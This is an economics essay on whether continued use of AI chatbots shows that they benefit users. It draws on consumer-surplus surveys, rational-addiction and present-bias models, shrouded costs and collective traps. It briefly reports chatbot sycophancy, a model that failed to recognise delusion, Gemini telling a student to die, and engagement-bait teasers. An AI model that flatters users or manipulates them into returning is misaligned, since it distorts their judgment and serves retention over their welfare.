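# Whether public opinion of AI products follows their harms to users, and whether harmful products can keep selling

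## What it means for a product to harm its users and still sell

Chatbots and AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support) have spread very quickly, and many people, including the heads of companies that sell them, take repeated use as a sign that users benefit. Critics answer that cigarettes, alcohol and some financial products have sold well for decades while harming the people who bought them. The disagreement matters to lawmakers because there would be much less need for regulation if people dropped products that hurt them.

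The usual example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by December it was counting more than 1.2 billion a week (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, so it does not equate more use with more benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a broader claim in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people know what is valuable in their lives, and that when a product designer disapproves of something users find valuable, the users are usually right.

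"Coming back" covers a wide range of behaviour. Someone who sends one message a week counts as a weekly user. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who pointed out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using the chatbot more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it.

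Smokers also keep returning to cigarettes even though smoking harms them, so returning to a product does not prove that it benefits the user. This is no evidence that ChatGPT resembles a cigarette, though some critics do make that stronger claim. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, likens AI companies to tobacco and fossil fuel firms, but her comparison is mostly about the sellers. She accuses the AI industry of knowingly misleading the public and of funding academics who then have a conflict of interest. A reader could accept all of this and still think that most chatbot users benefit from chatbots.

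### Three questions inside the dispute

The argument about smokers and chatbots runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

- Do users perceive the harm? Parents who painted a nursery with lead paint in the 1920s bought something that could damage a child's brain, and nothing in the look of the wall warned them.
- If they perceive it, do they buy less? Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, remarked in October 2026 that the people who call themselves anti-AI are using it anyway, as TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports.
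- Do continued sales show a net benefit? A cancer patient on chemotherapy and a gambler deep in debt may both know what they are suffering and both keep paying, yet the patient is probably better off for it and the gambler probably isn't.

Beschloss was generalising, and the people he described object partly to data centres, which means they object partly to what AI does to others. People have a weaker selfish reason to give up a chatbot they think is bad for their neighbours than one they think is bad for themselves.

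Falling sales are as unreliable a guide to harm as steady ones. Parents who refuse a good vaccine because of a false rumour perceive a harm that isn't there, and their children are worse off. So perceptions and sales can both overstate or understate the harm a product does.

The researcher Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that anyone who calls chatbots harmful or beneficial should say compared to what. A person who takes a mediocre answer from a chatbot is worse off if they would otherwise have seen a good doctor, but may be better off if they would otherwise have had no one to ask. A product harms its user on balance when the user ends up worse off than they would have been without it, so a product can do some harm without doing harm on balance. It can also be useful and harmful at once. The blogger Andy Masley argues that chatbots can't be useless, since a tenth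 of the world chooses to use them every week and would have to be too stupid to notice that they were useless. That is a fair point against people who call chatbots useless, but it doesn't show whether chatbots harm the people who use them.

### Value, price and hidden cost

Inferring that a product benefits people because they return to it relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of chips at a party to illustrate how this inference can fail. A guest finishes the bowl, so the host infers that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host correctly inferred what the guest wanted in the moment, but still made the guest's evening worse because the guest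 wanted something different afterwards. A company that tunes a product to whatever brings people back is in the same position as the host.

Where the inference does hold, economists can measure benefit in dollars. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay to get a product, and their consumer surplus is that amount minus the price. If someone would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and the subscription costs $20, their surplus is $30. Surplus can also be measured by willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product they already have. The subscriber who gives up the chatbot loses $50 of value but saves the $20 fee, so $30 should be enough to compensate them. (In practice the two measures can differ, because a poor person's means limit what they would pay but not what they would demand.) Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative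 AI worth?* uses willingness to accept, asking people whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200, and estimates Americans' surplus at $183 billion as of July 2026.

All of these measures are based on the value that the buyer sees. An internality is a harm that buyers do to their future selves and don't fully count when choosing. Let *v* be the value the buyer sees, *p* the price and *h* the part of the harm that the buyer leaves out. The buyer purchases when *v* is greater than *p*, but is better off only when *v* − *h* is greater than *p*. Whenever *v* is between *p* and *p* + *h*, the product sells and leaves its buyer worse off. Suppose that the subscriber above is slowly forgetting how to write, a harm equivalent to $40 for every month of use. They lose $10 a month ($50 − $40 − $20). A surveyor who asked about willingness to accept would still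 record a gain of $30, because the subscriber would answer based on the value they see.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Smoke from a neighbour's chimney is the textbook example of a cost, and a neighbour's vaccination is the textbook example of a benefit. Learning about an internality gives buyers a selfish reason to act on it, although they may fail to, while learning about an externality gives them only a moral reason.

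Harms also differ in how easily they can be traced. A diffuse harm is spread over so many people or so long a time that no single case clearly shows its cause. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand develops some mental illness in a given year, with or without chatbots. Among a billion chatbot users, that makes a million cases, and journalists will easily find ill people with disturbing chat logs. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, they would make 50,000 more people ill, a very serious harm, but nobody could tell the additional cases from the other million. Masley uses the first part of this reasoning, with figures he says are rough guesses, to argue that reports of chatbot users in crisis are roughly what one should expect at this scale. But similar reports would also appear if chatbots were causing serious harm, so individual stories can neither establish a diffuse harm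 nor rule it out.

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a table, before purchase, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after trying it. They can't judge a credence good even after using it, as with a car repair that may have been unnecessary or a vitamin pill that may do nothing. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into one category, because how soon a user can judge an answer depends on the request. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works, while one who asks for a recipe has to cook it first. A user who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable may never find out if the answer was right, and may go on thinking well of it for years.

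### The harms that critics allege

Critics, clinicians and plaintiffs accuse AI products of harming their users in roughly six ways.

- A chatbot can give wrong or dangerous advice about health, law or money to someone who then acts on it.
- Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant, can distort people's judgment of their own ideas and quarrels.
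- Users can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a danger that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) connect with the practice of training models to win approval in brief conversations.
- Chatbots can make mental illness worse, and an August article in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that their habit of validating the user can strengthen suicidal thoughts.
- People who hand over their writing or reasoning to a chatbot may lose the skill or never acquire it, an effect that *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) lists as deskilling.
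- Fluent output can give people false confidence in work that they produced with AI, so that they overrate both the work and their own understanding of it.

OpenAI has conceded part of this list. In its 2025 statement, it said it had withdrawn an update that made its model too agreeable, and it acknowledged rare instances in which 4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Other allegations have gone to courts and regulators. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, settled claims against it. According to Fortune (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission began examining in September 2025 how seven companies, including Meta, protect children who use chatbots as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative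 Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law.

Lawsuits and bills are evidence of concern about a harm, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. A September 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times compares compulsive chatbot use with other behavioural addictions, but calls it far too early for a formal diagnosis such as "chatbot addiction". It recommends that doctors ask about chatbots when a patient has new or worsening symptoms. Writers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, go further and want governments to treat AI companions as a public health threat rather than regulate them as ordinary technology.

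Most of these harms affect the user first. Loss of skill is the clearest internality, since the user saves an hour today but is less capable in some later year. Emotional dependence can work in a similar way. But few of the six harms affect only the user. Bad advice to a doctor or a financial adviser reaches a patient or a client. If a chatbot assures someone that they are in the right in a quarrel, their partner is harmed too, and false confidence in a report makes work for the colleague who has to fix it. Some of the reports that Tappin mentions concern users who went on to hurt other people. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* discusses two harms that don't pass through the user at all, effects on workers and on the environment. Those are externalities in the ordinary sense, and a chatbot could cause them while being excellent for everyone who uses it.

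### Who the buyer is

DoNews reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion users, of whom more than 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay for it. To the rest, the product "sells" only in the sense that they choose to use it. Their choice is still some evidence of how much they value it, but weaker evidence than a subscription. Someone who pays $20 a month thinks the product is worth at least that much to them, whereas someone who uses it for free thinks only that it is worth the time and trouble.

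The person who pays for an AI product is often not the person who uses it. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and schools and universities buy licences for their students. An employer's purchase shows what a manager thinks the tool is worth to the firm. The employee may like it, or may use it because the job now requires it. Who buys the tool also affects how a harm should be classified. A freelancer who pays for a chatbot and gradually loses the ability to write without it has suffered an internality. If an employee loses the same ability through a tool that the firm chose, the harm falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller, which makes it an externality, and the firm may have little reason to care so long as the work gets done. A school that buys a licence is in between, since it is responsible for what its pupils learn but does not itself suffer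 from the gaps in their education.

Advertisers are also buyers, and they pay for people's attention. Fortune notes that advertising is the core of Meta's business. MediaCat describes ChatGPT ending its answers with teasers, such as an offer to reveal a life-changing hack the user might have missed, and notes that better retention would make the chatbot more attractive to advertisers. When advertising funds a product, the company sells advertisers the same return visits it cites as evidence that users benefit.

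## The argument that sales show benefit

People who infer benefit from sales rely partly on return visits, but they start from the premise that users know more about their own use than observers do. An observer who sees someone talk to a chatbot every evening usually can't tell what that person wants from it or what they would be doing otherwise, but the person knows both.

Zuckerberg made this case in his interview with Patel. He said that condemning uses in advance "often cuts off value", and that people who disapprove of a popular use usually don't yet understand why its users value it. He said one of the main uses of Meta's assistant was preparing for difficult conversations with a partner or a boss. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade, because by his figures the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about 15. A lonely user compares an AI companion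 with an evening alone, rather than with the dinner among friends that a critic may have in mind.

The same reasoning applies to how people spend the time they save. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* uses data on households' web browsing to link ChatGPT use with more browsing for leisure. One explanation it considers is that people finish their online chores faster and spend the remaining time as they please. A critic who thinks they waste this time disagrees with them about how to spend leisure time, but hasn't shown that they are worse off.

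Patel, who described himself as fairly libertarian on this, replied that he wasn't sure TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spend on it. Zuckerberg can't easily answer this by deferring to users, because Patel was also deferring to them, but to what they say on reflection rather than what they do. Users' knowledge is also limited. Someone who rehearses a conversation with a chatbot knows what they want to get out of it, but may be no better than an observer at judging whether the advice is good.

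### Customers who can leave

Even if users can't judge a product in advance, they can stop using it when it disappoints them. OpenAI relies on this when it tells users that its goals are "aligned with yours" because people will want to subscribe long term if ChatGPT helps them. Leaving is also easy. In a March 2026 survey for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, American users of generative AI used 2.6 AI products on average, so most people who are unhappy with one chatbot already have another.

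The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition and legal liability will limit the harms of AI systems much as they limit the harms companies do, according to the web page *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways*. The page illustrates his view with a household robot that stabs its owner instead of loading a knife into the dishwasher. The owner can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to make robots that don't stab people.

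The executives who press this argument hardest run Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026) that businesses supply most of the company's revenue and don't want models that make things up or produce harmful output. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, gave the same reason in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025): "Businesses value trust and reliability."

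Some evidence suggests that they are right about business customers. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put the company's share of the business market at about a third, against 25% for OpenAI, though OpenAI disputes those figures. But Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its performance on work such as coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude in its office software because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. A buyer notices a broken spreadsheet within minutes, so a seller whose product fails in that way quickly loses customers to competitors. That pressure is much weaker for sellers of credence goods, such as legal advice that the customer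 can't check.

The Amodeis themselves describe cases where the market doesn't reward safety. Dario Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from attention, through advertising, and so have an incentive to make their products addictive. Daniela Amodei said that the founders of social media companies never set out to give teenage girls eating disorders, but did build for rapid growth. She also said that the conflict between safety and revenue at Anthropic had recently sharpened. The company was holding back a new class of model because hackers could misuse it, and customers who understood the reason still wanted access.

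That last case counts against the claim that unsafe AI won't sell, because buyers wanted a model that its seller thought too dangerous to release. Their interest makes sense if most of the danger fell on other people. Competition gives a company a reason to avoid harming its customers in ways they will notice, but much less reason to avoid harming anyone else.

Competition can also make a company less cautious. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and of always paying too little attention to everyday harms such as chatbot errors. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger reassures corporate buyers but may contribute to public distrust of AI.

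### Making the seller pay

Liability could deal with harms that customers don't notice or don't care about. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains how with the example of a railroad whose trains start fires. If the railroad must pay for the damage, it will pass some of the cost on to its passengers. It stays in business if the trains are worth more than the damage they cause, and otherwise has an incentive to shut down. A ban on starting fires might close a railroad that was well worth having.

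Liability of this kind would make it valid to infer benefit from sales. A buyer is better off only when the value they see, *v*, minus the harm they leave out, *h*, is greater than the price, *p*. If courts charge the seller *h* for every sale and the seller adds it to the price, the buyer purchases only when *v* is greater than *p* + *h*, which is the same condition. Nobody would then buy a product that left them worse off, even if they had never heard of the harm.

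This works only if sellers pay for the harm their products cause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says that companies which expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time have good reason to avoid lawsuits and burdensome rules. But it also says that market forces alone may produce too little safety, and it presents liability law and regulation as the remedy. Software companies can use disclaimers to avoid liability. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, courts threw out the disclaimers that once protected makers of physical products, but similar ones still hold in software contracts, and customers have almost no power to negotiate them. If a harm is diffuse, a victim may also be unable to show that the product caused it.

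*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tests whether companies reliably face fines, lawsuits or lost revenue when their AI harms other people. US securities rules require companies to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if such harms reliably led to these losses, companies would have to disclose them as risks. The researchers checked whether the companies responsible for 1,901 incidents of harm caused by AI systems had disclosed that type of risk. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed it either before the incident or in its next filing.

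The rate varied with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. So the argument from liability is weakest for harms to society at large. Harms to an identifiable user do often appear in filings, but a warning to investors doesn't show that the company later paid the user anything.

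### The price of a month without AI

The best attempt to measure the benefit is a paper that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen published in April 2026 through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They asked 1,908 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person answered yes or no to one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

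A single yes or no says little about one person's willingness to accept, but the answers together trace out a demand curve. The economists fitted a logit, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of accepting an offer of *p* dollars:

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here α sets how readily people accept an offer of $1, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the logarithm of the offer. The median, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area between $0 and $500 under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer. A user who would give up AI for $80 and no less refuses every offer below $80 and accepts every offer above it, so the area for that user alone is 80. Averaging these areas over all users gives the mean.

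The mean came to $124.50 a month. The economists multiplied it by their estimate of the number of American users aged 18 to 64, and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion, from a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users. Both figures are far above the $14.2 billion that the paper cites as an estimate of worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison by Collis and Brynjolfsson for 2024, with $97 billion of surplus against about $7 billion of US revenue.

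The median user, however, would have given up AI for a month for $11.48. If everyone valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The mean is much higher than the median because doubling the offer raised the chance that a user accepted by only about six percentage points. About 12% of respondents offered $500 refused it. If each person in that 12% is counted at exactly $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, nearly half. Only around 270 people would have seen the $500 offer, so roughly 30 people made those refusals.

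So most of the measured benefit goes to a minority, mostly heavy users. Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high valuation, and regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than that of infrequent users. Using AI at work added another $9.10. The popularity of chatbots therefore gives a misleading picture of the typical user, who finds them mildly useful and would accept less than the price of a subscription to give them up for a month.

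By July 2026, the total had grown to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update. Until March, the growth came mostly from higher valuations, but after March it came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. Existing users may have come to value AI a little less, or late adopters may tend to value it less than earlier ones.

### Rational addiction

Heavy users also buy most cigarettes, so a defender of revealed preference has to explain why addiction doesn't undermine the argument. The classic attempt is *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. They treat an addict as someone who weighs the future harm and decides that the product is still worth it.

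In their model, a person's past consumption, of cigarettes for example, builds up a stock, *S*, which fades over time if they stop. In a simplified form, if *c* is consumption this year and δ is the fraction of the stock that fades, next year's stock is (1 − δ)*S* + *c*. A larger stock lowers the person's wellbeing, as years of smoking damage the lungs, and makes the next cigarette more valuable to them, which makes the product habit-forming. The person chooses how much to smoke each year to maximise their wellbeing over their whole life, with later years discounted. They therefore weigh the benefit of each cigarette against its price and the future harm they expect from it, including the harm of a stronger habit.

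Suppose a pack costs $8 and does future harm that the smoker values today at $20. They buy it only if smoking it is worth more than $28 to them. They have already counted all of the harm, so *h* is zero, there is no internality, and every sale leaves them better off by their own judgment. In Becker and Murphy's account, addicts can still be unhappy. Someone may start smoking after a divorce or the loss of a job and be miserable, but they would be more miserable if someone took the cigarettes away. The model also fits a writer who knows that a chatbot is eroding their skill but prefers the free evenings.

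The model makes predictions that a theory of helpless addiction doesn't. It predicts that smokers will cut back as soon as they learn that a cigarette tax will rise next year, because keeping the habit will cost more. It also predicts that strong addictions will tend to end abruptly, because cutting down a little makes the next cigarette less valuable to the smoker, which leads to further cuts. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported that Americans did smoke less when future cigarette prices were higher.

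That finding shows that smokers think about the future, but not that they give it enough weight. People with present bias would also react to next year's tax, as Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi pointed out in 2001. The model also requires buyers to know the harm, or at least estimate it fairly. Smokers today can look up the risk of lung cancer, but ChatGPT has existed for only four years, so nobody knows yet what twenty years of using it does to a person's ability to write.

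### Would cigarettes pass the same test?

Nobody in the Stanford survey had to give anything up, so the answers may be exaggerated. The economists acknowledge this, but argue that any exaggeration probably affects each round of the survey alike, which makes changes over time more reliable than the levels. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared this kind of survey with experiments that paid people to stay off Facebook, and found that the results converged. That is reassuring about the method, though Facebook in 2018 was a more familiar product than AI is now.

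Researchers can also use real payments to study AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide got access at that cost, and everyone else got nothing. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the assistant is worth to them. Someone who values it at £5 but bids £3 misses a bargain if the cost is £4, and if they bid £8, they may have to pay £7.

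Real money makes people report more carefully what a product is worth to them, but it doesn't make them count harms that they don't know about or tend to discount. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains the survey method with the example of giving up coffee for a month, and the method would work just as well for cigarettes. If 25 million smokers wanted an average of $200 to go without cigarettes for a month, the measured surplus from smoking would be $60 billion a year. Part of each $200 would be compensation for withdrawal, which smokers wouldn't face if they had never smoked.

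The method could not have produced a negative value for any product, including cigarettes. Some smokers would pay for a month without smoking, but the survey cannot record this, because its lowest offer is to receive $1 and the fitted curve gives everybody a valuation above zero. Multiplying the monthly figure by 12 also overstates the yearly value of addictive products, since the first month of quitting is usually the worst. The economists suspect the opposite for AI, that people would want more than twelve times as much to give it up for a year as for a month. This is plausible for someone who needs AI at work, but less so for someone trying to break a habit.

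Defenders have two replies. A follower of Becker and Murphy would say that cigarettes should score well because smokers enjoy them and know the risks, and that other people's disapproval doesn't make the surplus any less real. The economists behind the survey make a weaker claim, saying that it is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out externalities, including "digital addiction", the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Some of those could turn out to be benefits. On this view, the $183 billion is only one part of the total effect on welfare, and critics can subtract any harm they can demonstrate.

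The survey also gives defenders some reason to think that AI is unlike cigarettes. People who used it to find information were about seven percentage points more reluctant to give it up, and those who used it for technical help were about six points more reluctant. The difference was only about four points for "self-expression", a category that includes chitchat, relationships and role play, and the evidence for that difference was weaker. This looks more like demand for a tool than a craving for company. But frequent use predicted reluctance better than any of these purposes did, which would be expected whether people find AI useful or use it out of habit.

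Critics who subtract uncounted harm from the surplus would have to show much more harm to erase the total than to show that the typical user is worse off. Using the March figures, uncounted harm would have to average more than $124.50 per user per month to erase the whole surplus. If AI did each user $15 of unnoticed harm a month, the harm would total about $21 billion a year and the country would still be about $150 billion ahead, but more than half of all users would be worse off for using AI.

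## The argument that harmful products can sell for decades

If AI does its typical user more harm than good and that user keeps using it, there must be a reason the harm doesn't deter them. Economists have proposed several possible explanations, mostly while studying other products. The explanations differ on whether the buyer knows about the harm, and therefore on whether a warning would help.

### Present bias

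Some buyers know about a harm, buy anyway and regret it later. Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), explain this by present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present over every later time. They keep most of Becker and Murphy's model of addiction but change how the smoker discounts the future. Becker and Murphy's smoker adds up present and future wellbeing, *U*, as

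*U*₀ + δ*U*₁ + δ²*U*₂ + …

where δ is a little below one. A smoker like this who plans to quit next year will still want to quit when next year comes. Gruber and Kőszegi multiply everything after the present by a second factor, β:

*U*₀ + β(δ*U*₁ + δ²*U*₂ + …)

If β is less than one, the smoker sincerely plans to quit next year, but when next year becomes the present, they put off quitting again.

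Suppose a product costs $1, gives $10 of pleasure now and does $15 of harm later, and the buyer gives the future half its proper weight (β = 0.5, with δ set to 1 for simplicity).

- What the buyer sees: $10 − $1 − (½ × $15) = +$1.50
- The long-run result: $10 − $1 − $15 = −$6

The buyer goes ahead, although they would have said no if asked a week earlier, when the pleasure was in the future too. The internality is $7.50, the half of the harm that they leave out of their decision. A $7.50 tax would turn their perceived gain of $1.50 into a loss of $6, so they would decline. Someone who got $20 of pleasure from the product would still buy it. If the $7.50 were returned to them, for example through an income tax cut, they would end up $4 better off ($20 − $1 − $15). A ban would deny them that gain. A warning label would achieve little here, because the buyer already knows about the $15.

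Smokers often behave like this. Gruber and Kőszegi cite evidence that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit, that the average smoker tried every eight and a half months, and that more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A rational addict would not need this punishment, because they could just smoke the amount they had planned.

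This evidence is only suggestive. Gruber and Kőszegi also found that smoking among women giving birth fell after states passed a cigarette tax but before the tax took effect. That fits both theories, and they say they have not proved present bias.

Even a slight bias would matter, because the harm is so large. By their estimate, smoking a pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, about a hundred times what it costs other people. With β at 0.9 over a month, they conclude that the tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher than if smokers were fully rational. Taxing the full tenth of the harm to themselves that smokers ignore would add about $3 a pack. Their figure can be lower because smokers who know they have this bias already smoke less today to reduce tomorrow's craving. The tax would have to be higher for smokers who are unaware of their bias.

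Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that selling self-control instead would work, because if one firm developed an injection that made smoking painful, another would profit by selling the antidote.

### Costs that buyers don't see

Buyers can't weigh a cost they have never heard of. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) shows why a competitor may have no reason to tell them about it, even though doing so seems like a way to win customers.

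Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, but end up spending $20 on them. For simplicity, the example assumes these extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A guest who thinks the stay is worth $90 books it, pays $100 in all and is $10 worse off.

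Now suppose a rival chain, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's. A guest who learns about Hilton's extras can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, at a cost of $10 in money and trouble. Staying at Hilton then costs the guest $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100. Transparent has paid to educate Hilton's customers without winning any of them, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

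Something similar could happen with chatbots. A company might warn writers that relying on its competitor's chatbot will erode their skills, and offer one that makes them do more of the work. A writer who believed the warning could write the first draft themselves and keep their current chatbot instead of switching. But the argument applies only to harms that an informed customer can easily avoid while keeping the product. Parents who learn that a toy contains lead can't avoid the lead without giving up the toy, so a maker of safe toys has good reason to tell them.

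Buyers can also believe in a benefit that doesn't exist. Ran Spiegler published a model of this in "The Market for Quacks" (2006), and in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) he retells it with unskilled tipsters who guess the winners of horse races. A customer remembers one past race, checks who named the winner, and hires the cheapest of those tipsters. With ten horses and five tipsters, the tipsters do best by each backing a different horse, so that one of them will have been right in half of all races. They can then charge the full value of a correct prediction. Competition pushes the price down to zero only when there are at least twice as many tipsters as horses. Spiegler suggests that alternative medicine and actively managed investment funds work in much the same way.

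Customers who checked a hundred races would see through the tipsters. But Spiegler also describes a mistake that no amount of data would correct. In his example, a dietary supplement does nothing for health but prevents an abnormal blood test result that everyone who is unwell would otherwise have. Buyers notice that people with abnormal results are always ill, conclude that the abnormality causes the illness, and pay for the supplement to prevent the abnormality. A student could make the same mistake with a chatbot. Students who write clearly usually understand their subject, so one whose essays become clearer with AI may wrongly conclude that they understand the subject better.

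Sellers of a useless product need not be dishonest. *A Normal Market*, a study of advertisements for more than 300 patent medicines in English newspapers between 1769 and 1822, argues that the makers believed in their remedies and that doctors held the same false beliefs as the customers. That is a reason for caution in calling such a market a fraud, even though the medicines did not work.

### Harm to people other than the buyer

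A person can judge correctly what a product is worth to them and still harm others by buying it. In a town of 10,000 households, a wood stove might be worth $300 a winter to its owner, after the cost of the stove and the wood, while its smoke does 5 cents of damage to every household, or $500 in total. If every household has a stove, each one gains $300 and suffers $500 of smoke damage, leaving it $200 worse off than if nobody had one. But a household that gives up its own stove loses $300 and avoids only 5 cents of damage. Leaflets about the smoke would persuade only people who cared a great deal about their neighbours to give up their stoves, whereas a tax of $500 a stove would persuade nearly everyone.

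This problem differs from smoking, where most of the harm falls on the smoker. Gruber's *Smoking Internalities* explains that the costs smokers impose on public health insurance look small because many smokers die before collecting much of their pensions.

Employers and schools create a related problem when they buy AI tools for other people to use. Suppose a tool adds $100 a month to what an employee produces, costs the firm $30, and erodes skills that would have been worth $90 a month to the employee later. The firm gains $70, so it renews the licence, but the employee loses $90, which leaves the two of them $20 worse off overall. An employee who knew this could demand $90 more in pay, and the firm would then cancel. But few employees could estimate the loss, and junior ones have little bargaining power. Pupils have even less. Parents who buy AI subscriptions for their children, a choice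 researchers have studied in an experiment, at least have strong reasons to care about the result.

An employer can also make choices that harm people it hasn't hired yet. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a 2025 model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks through which novices would have picked up unwritten knowledge by working alongside experts. Each firm saves money, but the next generation learns less, and the economy may grow more slowly in the long run.

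### Collective traps

A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether TikTok and Instagram are traps. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to quit alone, and then how much it would be worth to them if everyone quit.

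Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's wellbeing if they use a product that a fraction *X* of other people also use, and *u*(0, *X*) their wellbeing if they don't. Set wellbeing to zero for a world where nobody uses it. For a free product, a person is in a trap when

*u*(1, *X*) > *u*(0, *X*), but *u*(1, *X*) < 0

Users of a harmful product can be better off using it than being left out, but worse off than if it didn't exist. Ordinary measures of consumer surplus capture only the gap between the utility of using the product, *u*(1, *X*), and the utility of being left out, *u*(0, *X*). That gap can be large because the product is good or because being left out is miserable.

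Bursztyn and colleagues recruited the students online in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis includes 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of map apps, along with some people who didn't use the social platforms. Users answered three questions about shutting down their accounts for four weeks:

1. How much would you need to be paid to do it while everyone else carries on?
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university had also been asked to do it for money?
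3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students do it, including you?

As in *PRISM-X*, the payment rules rewarded honest answers. The researchers told participants that the mass shutdown would go ahead only at universities where two-thirds of students signed up.

Users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if other students stayed on. They wanted $39 and $37 if other students had also been asked to quit. But they would pay an average of $24 to have everyone, including themselves, quit TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. (An article by Donaldson (2026), *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives $59 and $28 for TikTok, which are figures from an earlier draft.) Together, the $55 and $24 averages imply that being the only student off TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus without it.

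When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Non-users wanted TikTok gone even more than users did, and 83% of them would have paid something to shut it down for four weeks. Users of map apps still valued those apps highly when asked about everybody losing them, so the way the researchers asked the question doesn't alone explain the result for social media.

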